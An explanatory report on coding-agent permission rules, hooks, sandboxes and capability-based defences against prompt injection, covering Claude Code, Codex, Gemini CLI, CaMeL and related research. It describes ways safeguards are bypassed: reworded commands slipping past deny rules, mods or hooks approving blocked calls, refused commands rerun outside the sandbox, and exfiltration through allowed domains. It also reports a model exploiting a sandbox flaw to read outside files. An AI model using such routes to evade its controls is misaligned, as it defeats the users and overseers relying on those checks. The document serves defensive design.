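Other managed settings let an organisation remove auto mode or bypassPermissions mode. A repository's settings cannot start a session in either mode, so a downloaded project cannot relax step 4 of the procedure as far as those modes would.

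### Blocking a skill by name

A user can block a skill itself, as well as the tools it uses. The model invokes skills through a tool called Skill, which permission rules can match like any other tool. According to Anthropic, denying `Skill` stops the model from using any skill, while denying `Skill(deploy *)` blocks only the `deploy` skill, whatever its arguments.

Deny rules are broader than allow rules. A rule that denies `Skill(deploy)` also covers a skill named `deploy` in a subdirectory, even if Claude Code lists it under a longer name such as `apps/web:deploy`. Before version 2.1.260, the rule did not cover skills in subdirectories. An allow rule matches only the skill's own name and the name that the model used to invoke it.

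Deny rules control what the model can invoke. Setting a skill to "off" in `skillOverrides` also hides it from the user's menu. Two intermediate values keep the skill in the menu, but one shows the model only the skill's name and the other hides the skill from the model entirely. This setting is useful for skills in a shared repository because the user doesn't have to edit a file that belongs to the whole team. It doesn't affect plugin skills, which users manage separately.

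Blocking a skill does not block the commands in its instructions. If a user denies only a "deploy" skill that ends by running `git push`, the model can still request a push for another reason. To prevent that, the user would have to deny `git push` itself.

### What disallowed-tools adds

A skill's author can set the `disallowed-tools` field, which works like a temporary deny rule for whole tools. Anthropic suggests it for skills that run unattended. For example, an author might remove `AskUserQuestion`, which asks the user questions, from a skill that runs in a background loop, because no one would be there to answer.

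An author can use the `disallowed-tools` field to keep a well-meant skill from making mistakes, such as a review skill editing code it should only comment on. The field gives no protection against a hostile author, who can leave it out. A deny rule in settings, by contrast, comes from someone other than the skill's author and lasts until somebody removes it.

### Hooks

A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in its work. The PreToolUse hook matters most for permissions. It runs before the permission prompt and can block the tool call, force a prompt, or let the call go ahead without one.

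Claude Code blocks a call that matches a deny rule, and prompts the user about a call that matches an ask rule, even if a hook has approved the call. A hook can also block a call that matches an allow rule. Anthropic documents this behavior for hooks in settings files and in plugins.

Hooks can therefore make exceptions that rules alone cannot. Anthropic suggests that a user who wants to approve all shell commands except a few can allow `Bash` and add a hook that rejects those few. The hook receives the full command and can apply any test its author can program, such as checking every web address in the command against a list. However, the user then relies heavily on one script, because in Manual mode any dangerous command that the hook misses runs without a prompt.

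A second type, the PermissionRequest hook, can answer a permission prompt in the user's place, so an ask rule doesn't guarantee that a person has looked at the call. In the worked example, a hook of this type could approve commits automatically even if the organisation wanted a human to approve each one. An organisation that needs a human decision should check its hooks as well as its rules.

A skill can also define hooks in the `hooks` field of its header. Claude Code runs these hooks from the time someone invokes the skill until the session ends, so they outlast the skill's tool grant, which ends with the turn. A review of a repository's skills should therefore include this field as well as `allowed-tools`, although Anthropic's warning about untrusted repositories covers only the tool list.

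Organisations can use the managed setting `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` to require hooks to come from plugins. Under that policy, a personal or project skill that declares its own hooks generally loses its pre-approved tools as well. The skill's author can restore the pre-approved tools by deleting the hooks or moving the skill into a marketplace plugin.

### Limits of rules for commands

Anthropic states that a rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code splits compound commands and strips certain prefixes, then compares the rule with the command text the model wrote. The rule covers the form that the model usually writes, but the same program can start in other ways that don't match. Anthropic includes this caveat with its own example of a rule against `git push`.

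How much this matters depends on why the model is making the request. If a skill's author carelessly included a push among the steps, the model will probably write the command in the usual way and the deny rule will stop it. The rule offers less protection against a hostile skill or a prompt injection, because the attacker can influence how the model words the command. The risk falls between these two cases when a model with no malicious instructions has just been refused and is trying another way to finish its task.

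Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however a command is worded. A hook is another option, since it can examine the whole command with logic the user writes.

Allow rules that restrict a command's arguments have the same weakness. For example, a user who wants the agent to download files from only one website might write a pattern that includes the site's address. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. It suggests denying the shell's download commands and allowing the WebFetch tool for chosen sites, with a sandbox as a backup for both.

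### Limits of rules for files

Which folder a file rule protects can depend on which settings file contains the rule. In a project's settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects the project's `secrets` folder. In the user's own settings, the same line protects a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps its user configuration, and doesn't protect the one in the project. The line is valid in both files, so a user who copies it from one to the other could easily believe that it still protects the same folder. A path from the root of the disk starts with `//`, and a path from the user's home folder starts with `~/`.

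A rule can also name the wrong tool. Claude Code accepts `Grep(docs/**)` as a deny rule but does not check searches against it. To keep the search tool out of a folder, the user has to deny `Read(docs/**)`. Rules about changing particular files should name Edit, not Write. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect, though some users may expect it to hide files from the agent.

Claude Code usually prints a warning at startup if a deny rule contains a tool name it doesn't recognize, but it doesn't warn about a misspelled field in a skill's header.

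Even a correct Read rule can fail to block access to a file. It doesn't cover scripts that open files themselves, and Anthropic says it makes a best-effort attempt to apply Read rules to all of its built-in reading and search tools.

### Extensions that can override a deny rule

Deny rules do not always hold. Claude Code ignores a deny rule for the built-in tool EndConversation as long as the model has any other tool available. A more important exception involves mods, extensions that users can install. Some mods answer permission checks after the PreToolUse hooks have run. If the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked, or one that an ask rule would have put to the user.

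With managed settings or one of those logins, the refusals and prompts stay in place by default, but the organisation can let mods override its deny rules. An API key, which gives direct access to Anthropic's models, doesn't count as such a login. A company's automated jobs may therefore lack this protection even when its developers have it, unless the machines that run the jobs have managed settings.

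Because of the exception for mods, an individual user's deny rules are only as reliable as the mods on the machine, so choosing a mod deserves at least as much care as choosing a skill. The exception applies only if the user has installed a mod, and it does not let an ordinary skill override a deny rule through its allowed-tools list.

### Precedence in OpenAI Codex

Codex also applies the most restrictive matching rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, which labels the feature experimental, describes three decisions: forbidden, prompt and allow. If several rules match a command, forbidden overrides prompt, and prompt overrides allow. A user who forbids `git push`, requires a prompt for `git commit` and allows `git` would get the same results for the three git commands as in Claude Code.

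In Codex, however, "allow" has a different meaning. Codex's rules control which commands can run outside its sandbox, and an allowed command runs there without a prompt. An allow rule that is too broad therefore removes both the sandbox and the prompt for every command it matches.

A Codex rule applies to commands that begin with certain words, which the user writes as a list, such as `["git", "push"]`. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part, so an allow rule for `git add` doesn't approve a deletion that follows it on the same line. It treats more complicated scripts as a single command, so an allow rule for one step can't approve the whole script.

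Codex helps authors check whether a rule does what they intended. The author can list examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows which rules apply to a given command and the strictest decision among them. An author can also give a reason for forbidding a command and recommend an alternative, and Codex may include both in its rejection message. Recommending an alternative helps because a blocked model often tries something else.

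Codex loads a repository's rules, including those that forbid commands, only if the user trusts the project's configuration, whereas Claude Code applies a project's deny rules without waiting for trust. A maintainer's deny rules therefore don't protect a Codex user who hasn't yet trusted the project. Codex administrators can enforce restrictive rules separately, through `requirements.toml`.

### Precedence in Gemini CLI

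Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, uses numbers instead. According to Google's *Policy engine*, every rule has a priority, and the matching rule with the highest priority wins, whether it allows, denies or asks. The author gives the rule a number from 0 to 999, and Gemini CLI adds a base that depends on where the rule comes from:

final priority = base + (author's number ÷ 1000)

The base is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for users and 5 for administrators. Base 3 belongs to project rules, which Google has currently disabled. (Google's worked examples use lower bases for users and administrators than its table does, but the order is the same.)

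Suppose a user gives a rule that denies `git push` the number 100, so its final priority is 4.100. If the user also allows all git commands with the number 50, the allow rule has a priority of 4.050 and the push stays blocked. If the allow rule's number is 200 instead, its priority is 4.200 and the push runs. An administrator's rule that allows git has a priority of at least 5, so it overrides the user's deny rule whatever numbers the user chooses.

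Gemini CLI's priority numbers allow exceptions that Claude Code's rules cannot express. For example, a user can deny all git commands and then allow `git log` by giving that rule a higher number. But anyone who finds a deny rule also has to check for a higher-priority rule that allows the command. Users also can't be sure their own restrictions will hold if an administrator's rules are looser. Claude Code's approach seems safer for people who combine rules from several authors, while Gemini CLI's seems more convenient for one person who maintains a single careful list.

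The two hosts are otherwise similar. Gemini CLI hides a tool from the model if a rule denies it without any condition on its arguments. In a non-interactive session, it treats a rule that would prompt the user as a denial. Its yolo mode approves every tool, but through a built-in rule that, by Google's formula, has a lower priority than any deny rule from a user or an administrator.

Gemini CLI checks that ordinary users cannot edit the folder with the administrator's rules. If the check fails, it ignores the rules in that folder. This prevents someone from adding a rule that appears to come from an administrator, but a mistake in the folder's permissions can also switch off an organisation's deny rules.

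These rules now matter mainly to organisations. Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences kept their access, and Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that paid API keys would also continue to work.

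The successor appears to have dropped the numbers. Enola.dev's *Google Antigravity*, a page on a third-party wiki, gives the successor's order as deny, then ask, then allow. Cursor's command-line agent also gives deny rules precedence over allow rules. Kiro, another coding agent, uses the order deny, ask, allow and gives no settings scope precedence over another. It stores each user's rules for a project outside the repository, so that a copied repository cannot bring permission rules with it.

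## How sandboxes limit what a permitted tool can reach

Claude Code checks the text of a command against its permission rules before the command starts, but the rules have no effect once the command is running. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt by the running process to open a file or connect to a server, regardless of the command text that started it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox's limits therefore hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

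Sandboxing matters most for the scripts that come with a skill. When the "render-chart" skill from Anthropic's documentation runs `render.sh`, the permission system checks one command line. The script may start a dozen other programs, and the permission system checks none of them. In a sandbox, each of those programs inherits the limits of the process that started it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners as programs that inherit Codex's limits.

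Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. Without the sandbox, permission rules "are the only layer you have", according to the slides from UT Austin.

### Files

On macOS, both hosts use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex adds seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the Linux kernel, and sometimes falls back on Landlock, another Linux access control. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows.

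By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Users have to specify which of those files to block.

The sandbox blocks writes to some files inside the project, including Claude Code's settings files, the `.claude/skills` folder and git's hooks. A sandboxed script in a project skill can't, for example, rewrite the skill's `allowed-tools` line. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit such files could grant itself permissions, or add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Allow rules don't lift this protection, but turning off file isolation altogether does. Codex similarly keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only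 inside a writable project.

When two entries in the sandbox's read settings overlap, the entry with the narrower path applies. For example, a user can block reads of the whole home folder but allow reads of the current project inside it. An allow rule in the permission settings can't make this kind of exception.

### Network connections

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, an isolated set of network connections that in this case leads nowhere. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to pass traffic on. A connection then goes through these steps:

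1. The command asks the proxy for a host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy compares the name with the lists of denied and allowed domains. It refuses a denied host in every permission mode. The allowed list starts empty.
3. If the host is on neither list, Claude Code asks the user in Manual mode. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. In bypassPermissions mode, the connection goes ahead.
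4. For an approved name, the proxy looks up the address and normally refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or another local address.

With the `strictAllowlist` setting, the proxy blocks any host not on the allowed list, even in bypassPermissions mode. Organisations can use a managed setting, `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, to do the same with their own list.

Codex disables network access by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user sets domain rules. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

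The proxy in Claude Code allows or blocks connections based on the host's name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox, and that a program may be able to disguise which host it is contacting. Organisations that need a stronger guarantee can supply a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

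File and network limits depend on each other. If a sandbox limited only file writes, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. If it limited only network access, the agent could alter files on the system to regain that access.

### How permission rules become part of the sandbox

Claude Code merges the paths and domains in its permission rules with the sandbox's own settings. This works in one direction only, so the same restriction can cover more or less depending on where the user writes it:

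| What the user writes | Claude Code's own file and web tools | Sandboxed commands |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deny rule `Read(~/.aws/**)` | Cannot read the folder | Cannot read the folder |
| Sandbox setting `denyRead` for `~/.aws` | No effect | Cannot read the folder |
| Allow rule `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Can fetch from the site without a prompt | Can connect to the site |
| Sandbox setting `allowedDomains` with `example.com` | No effect | Can connect to the site |

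It is therefore better to put restrictions in permission rules and exceptions that only commands need in sandbox settings. The merging also widens the effect of answering a network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves that answer as a WebFetch allow rule, which lets the web tool fetch from the site too.

Claude Code also combines the sandbox lists from different settings files, so a repository's settings can add writable folders or name commands that run outside the sandbox, but they can't switch off file isolation. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores repository entries that loosen the sandbox if the administrator has required the sandbox in certain ways, such as by forbidding commands from running outside it. For everyone else, a repository's sandbox settings deserve the same review as its skills.

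### Why sandboxed commands can run without a prompt

When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, sandboxed commands run without approval by default because the sandbox already limits the damage they can do. Anthropic calls this auto-allow mode. It applies even in Manual mode, so a shell command can change the project's files without a prompt, although the file-editing tool would still need approval. Users who want both the sandbox and the prompts can choose regular permissions.

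In auto-allow mode, deny rules still block matching commands, and commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting critical folders go through the usual permission checks. An ask rule for particular commands, such as `Bash(git push *)`, also still forces a prompt. But when a command runs in the sandbox, Claude Code skips an ask rule that covers the whole shell, `Bash`, except in plan mode, which is for planning work before carrying it out.

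A rule that requires approval for every shell command is a general precaution against what commands might reach, and the sandbox already limits much of that. But a push could do harm even if it touches only permitted files and an approved server, so the sandbox doesn't replace a rule about pushes.

Auto-allow mode makes much of a skill's pre-approval redundant. In the earlier "commit" skill example, `git add` needed approval again once the user sent a second message. In the sandbox, it would run without a prompt in both turns, even without the skill's grant. Pre-approval matters more when a command has to run outside the sandbox.

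### Commands that leave the sandbox

If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can analyse the failure and ask to rerun it without the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow the command. dontAsk mode blocks it, and bypassPermissions mode lets it run.

An allow rule that matches the command also approves this second attempt, so a user who allowed `npm test` to avoid prompts may also have allowed it to run with full access to the machine. Reviewers should assume that a skill's grant can have the same effect.

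Users can disable this option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, or keep it and add an ask rule that forces a prompt for every attempt to use it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but exits if `failIfUnavailable` is enabled. OpenAI states that Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system's sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy. That is closer to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

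### One script, with and without a sandbox

Suppose a skill has a Python script that draws a map of the project's files. The user approves the command that starts it. The script also tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, a file outside the project with the keys to the user's Amazon cloud account. Whether it succeeds depends on two choices the user made earlier:

| Sandbox | Deny rule for reading `~/.aws` | Can the script read the file? |
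| :- | :- | :- |
| Off | No | Yes |
| Off | Yes | Yes |
| On | No | Yes |
| On | Yes | No |

The deny rule doesn't help when the sandbox is off, because it doesn't cover files that a script opens by itself. If the sandbox is on but there is no deny rule, the script can still read the keys, though sending them elsewhere is harder. In Manual mode, the user would see a prompt if the script tried to reach an unfamiliar host, which should look odd for a script that draws a map. But the script could also print the keys, which would put them in the command output that goes to the model. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model's provider.

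With both the sandbox and the deny rule in place, the operating system blocks the read, and the script receives an error. The model may then ask to run the script again outside the sandbox, where the deny rule would no longer restrict it. If the user had approved the script through a lasting allow rule, that run would start without a prompt. Users can rely on the block only if they have disabled runs outside the sandbox.

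Claude Code has other settings that can protect the file. `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which limits the file tools, also stops sandboxed commands from reading most of the home folder. A `credentials` setting can block access to chosen files and remove chosen environment variables, where programs often keep keys.

The same setting can mask a key instead of blocking it. The command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key in requests to hosts that the user has approved for it. A script could use a GitHub token this way without having access to it. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, an option that Anthropic still labels experimental. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not files, which it blocks instead.

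Codex's defaults limit writing and network access rather than reading. OpenAI's example of a stricter profile denies reads across the disk, then allows them in the workspace and the system folders that common tools need. Under that profile, the script couldn't read the keys.

### What the shell sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for files and the web run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access. MCP servers are programs that give the agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

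For skills, hooks are the most important of these gaps. The sandbox would confine a script that the model runs from the shell, but not the same script if it ran as a hook in the skill's header. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar skill should therefore read its hooks even more carefully than its other scripts.

Codex has similar gaps. Its sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers or connectors to outside apps, which have their own controls. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval before calling one of their tools if it is marked as destructive. This protects against accidents but relies on developers to mark their tools honestly.

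### Containers and virtual machines

A user can close these gaps by isolating the whole host program. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package still in research preview, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. A container, which packages a program with its own files and network rules, isolates the same parts. A virtual machine adds further isolation by running its own kernel, the core of the operating system, and Anthropic describes it as the strongest separation.

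Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. It tells users who turn off all permission prompts to always run Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

The agent can still damage or leak whatever is inside the boundary, so keeping secrets outside is as important as the boundary itself. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available only during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions that holds the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox and checks, for example, that a push goes only to the intended branch.

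According to Docker, Docker Agent's virtual machine cannot access the skill folders on the user's computer. Instead, Docker Agent copies the local skills, tries to remove any secrets from the copy, and gives the agent read-only access to it. A script in the virtual machine therefore can't alter the user's installed skills.

### Prompts saved and tools that stop working

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of users, the tasks or the counting method, so other teams may not see the same reduction. It was also published before auto mode became the default. For people who already see few prompts, sandboxing has fewer to remove, and its main benefit is limiting damage.

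There is less evidence on the performance overhead of sandboxes. In documentation from May 2026, Anthropic called it minimal and said some file operations may be slightly slower, but gave no measurements.

Incompatibility is probably the bigger drawback. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect, because they don't use the proxy. On macOS, git can't reach a server over SSH, and `gh` may fail when it checks a server's certificate.

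For several of these tools, Anthropic suggests listing their commands as exceptions that run outside the sandbox. These commands regain the user's full access, though they still go through the normal permission checks. A pattern that covers every `gh` command would exempt them all from the sandbox, much as the broad grant in Anthropic's pull-request skill exempts commands from prompts. If a tool only needs one more folder or website, adding that to the sandbox's lists is safer.

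### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Any sandbox can have weaknesses that its makers missed. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

How much such a flaw matters depends partly on whether the model exploits it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. This suggests that the newer model is less likely to exploit such a flaw, but it isn't evidence that the sandboxes are stronger. It also doesn't measure what a hostile script could do, because a script could attempt an escape even if the model would not.

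## What capability-based designs guarantee in theory

A sandbox applies the same access rules to everything that runs inside it. If it allows access to a folder, every script from every skill can read that folder. A capability-based design gives each program its own list of resources it may use, so two scripts on the same machine can have very different access.

Two researchers at MIT published the idea of capabilities in 1966, in a paper on how programs belonging to many people could share one computer. In their scheme, each computation has a list of capabilities. A capability identifies one object, such as a block of stored data, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list. The program can't access any object that isn't on the list, because it has no way to refer to that object.

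### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

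The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which one to use. Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. If the compiler rejected every file in its own folder, it would also reject requests from people with legitimate access there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare let programs switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

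With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy's company built an operating system on this principle, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on his product.

A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's access while reading text by people who don't have that access. If text on a web page causes the agent to delete a file, the host receives an ordinary request from the user's own agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. It proposes limiting the agent to actions that every member of the chain is allowed to take.

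### Giving a skill only named resources

When Anthropic's "render-chart" skill runs its script without a sandbox, the script can open any file that the user can. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, traces this kind of problem to the way most systems store permissions. Each file has a list of who may use it. Such lists are hard to maintain when the possible users change constantly, so designers give rights to whole user accounts, and every program a person runs gets the same access. Capability systems give rights to each running program separately.

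In a capability design, the host could open the chart's data file for reading and its output file for writing, then start the script with those two handles and no other access. The script couldn't read the user's cloud keys even if it contained their exact path. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". The user wouldn't need a deny rule for the keys, or for any other file that nobody had thought to protect. FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, supports this technique with a mode in which a process gives up its user's general permissions and keeps only the handles it holds or later receives.

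Such grants can also expire. Replying to critics who said a capability can't be taken back once a program has it, Miller and colleagues point out that the program can be given access to a forwarder instead. The forwarder passes requests to the real resource, and the grantor can switch it off. A host could switch off a skill's forwarders at the end of the turn, and any script or subagent still running would immediately lose its access.

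Someone still has to choose which resources to grant, which is much harder for an open-ended request than for a script that draws a chart from one file. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege by starting a temporary agent for each task with only the data that task needs. A separate component selects the data, so the protection depends on how accurately it does so.

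### Indirect influence

Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this for a small programming language with strict capability rules in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. The rules prevent attacks like the one at Tymshare, in which the attacker explicitly points the deputy at a target, but not every attack in which the attacker influences the deputy's choice indirectly.

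Suppose a compiler holds capabilities for both its statistics file and the billing file, and a number in the user's input determines which one it writes to. The user can then make the compiler overwrite the billing file without handing it a capability.

Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities do prevent all such attacks if programs are restricted in certain ways, but the restrictions would make the language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking each value's provenance (where it came from) gives the same protection with fewer restrictions. This result matters for agents because a web page normally influences an agent indirectly, by contributing text before the agent decides how to use access it already has.

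### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with provenance tracking. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival design, describes two language models in CaMeL, one that plans and one that reads. A run goes through these steps:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program of tool calls, before the agent reads any outside data.
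2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. If the program needs information from an email or a web page, the reading model extracts it. The planning model never sees the text.
4. Tags on each value record where it came from, and they stay with the value as the program uses it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the call depends on untrusted data in a way the policy forbids, the interpreter refuses it and the run ends.

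Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's email and send the summary to Jane, a colleague. The program reads the email, gets a summary and sends it to Jane's address, which comes from the user's contacts. An attacker who hides instructions in the email can still distort the summary, but can't get the user's files sent elsewhere, because the program has no such step.

If the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address the email gives, the steps are still fixed, but the attacker can choose the recipient. *SPA* (2026), another design that plans first, states that "fixing control flow does not fix information flow." To prevent such attacks, the address carries a tag that marks it as untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message.

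CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but a classical capability gives the program that holds it the right to use a resource, while a CaMeL tag is attached to a piece of data and only limits what the program may do with that data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction between labels, which restrict the movement of data, and capabilities, which also cover who holds a right, for what purpose, and whether someone has narrowed or revoked it. CaMeL's tags are closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied than to the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler.

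### What CaMeL guarantees, and when

If the design works as intended, text in an email cannot add a tool call to the program or supply a value where the policy requires a trusted one. Neither protection requires a model to detect the attack, whereas protection in Claude Code's auto mode depends on the classifier's judgement.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a small formal model with CaMeL-style tags. The proof compares two agents that run the same plan under the same checks, except that the first may obey instructions in untrusted text and the second never does. The first agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can use it to tell apart only those secrets that some input to the second agent would also reveal. Disclosures that are part of the task therefore don't count as leaks.

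By this standard, the tagged agent is secure however the reading model behaves. Without the tags, it leaks. Dongol also found two conditions under which the tagged agent leaks:

- The attacker can see the requests that the agent makes, including refused ones. An error message or a log could reveal them.
- The plan branches on a tagged answer. If the reading model has access to a secret, an attacker can make its yes or no depend on that secret. The agent then does one of two visible things, and the choice reveals the answer even if neither action contains any tagged data.

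The second condition is the same kind of indirect influence that defeats classical capabilities.

The proofs also assume that every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor, the component that enforces the policy. A skill's script that opens its own network connection would break this assumption unless a sandbox stopped it. Attackers must also be unable to write to any source the system trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't be a trusted source. A new session must clear everything the model retained from earlier untrusted text, and memory that carries such text between sessions would violate this requirement.

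Dongol excludes agents in which the model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare the calls against. The exclusion applies to the usual way of working in Claude Code, where the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. The guarantee is therefore a reason to build agents differently, but it does not apply to the coding agents most people use now.

Skills raise a further difficulty for CaMeL, which protects the user from what the agent reads during a task by fixing the plan in advance. The planning model would have to read a skill's instructions to follow them, so a hostile skill could shape the plan from the start. If the system instead treated the instructions as untrusted data, the planner couldn't follow them.

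An implementation can also fall short of the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that data-flow tracking is easy to get wrong at its boundaries. It presents a host whose interpreter has machine-checked security proofs, so they apply to the running program as well as to a simplified description of it.

### What the fixed plan costs

*Trident* reports tests of CaMeL on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ReplanInject. AgentDojo is a widely used set of 97 agent tasks with attacks hidden in the data. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on content that the agent reads during the task.

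| Benchmark | Model | Tasks CaMeL completed without an attack | Successful attacks with no defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 68.1% | 0% |
| ReplanInject | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9% | 12.9% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, as the theory predicts. The AgentDojo result for Sonnet 4.5 adds little evidence, because that model resisted every attack even without a defence. CaMeL roughly halved the task completion rate on AgentDojo, which was 82.5% and 86.6% for the two models without a defence.

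The ReplanInject scores are much worse, but Trident designed that benchmark to test tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, and it reused CaMeL's own AgentDojo policies. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, counting those with and without attacks. In 574 runs it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reading model failed to extract what the program needed.

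If a user writes "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", the planner can plan almost nothing in advance. Many requests to coding agents have the same problem, such as the earlier one to fix failing tests.

### Limiting how much the data can influence the plan

*Trident* proposes a compromise in which untrusted data may influence the plan, but only by a measured amount. The planner still can't read the text, though it can pass free text to a tool where the policy permits. The planner can also send the reading model questions, provided each has a fixed set of possible answers, and the monitor counts every answer against a budget. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded.

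If the two budgets are β and σ bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions when the trusted inputs, user decisions and random choices are fixed. Budgets of three and two bits allow at most 32 sequences. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. Proofs checked by the software Lean establish this limit and show that every call the agent carries out must pass a fixed policy written by an administrator.

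The limit is very loose for real tasks. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first kind and 5 to 10 of the second, and 24 bits would allow almost 17 million sequences. In the main tests the budgets were too high to stop anything, and *Trident* attributes the security results to the hidden text, the policy and the user's review. A large budget alone offers little reassurance, because a single bit is enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

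### When several skills share permissions

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, apply a simpler idea directly to skills. In their system, SIGIL, auditors review each skill before it enters a registry, and a loader checks it again before the model receives it. The skill comes with a manifest that declares its tools, the data it may use and limits on its behaviour. For a single skill, the loader requires that

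declared tools ⊆ user's tools

and applies the same test to data. If a skill asks for more than the user has, the loader asks the user for additional authorisation or stops. In Claude Code, a skill's allowed-tools list removes prompts, whereas a SIGIL manifest sets out everything the skill expects to use.

If a task needs several skills, they share by default only the tools that all of them declare:

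shared tools = tools of skill 1 ∩ tools of skill 2 ∩ … ∩ tools of skill n

Any tool that some but not all of the skills declare needs the user's explicit authorisation. The same applies to data.

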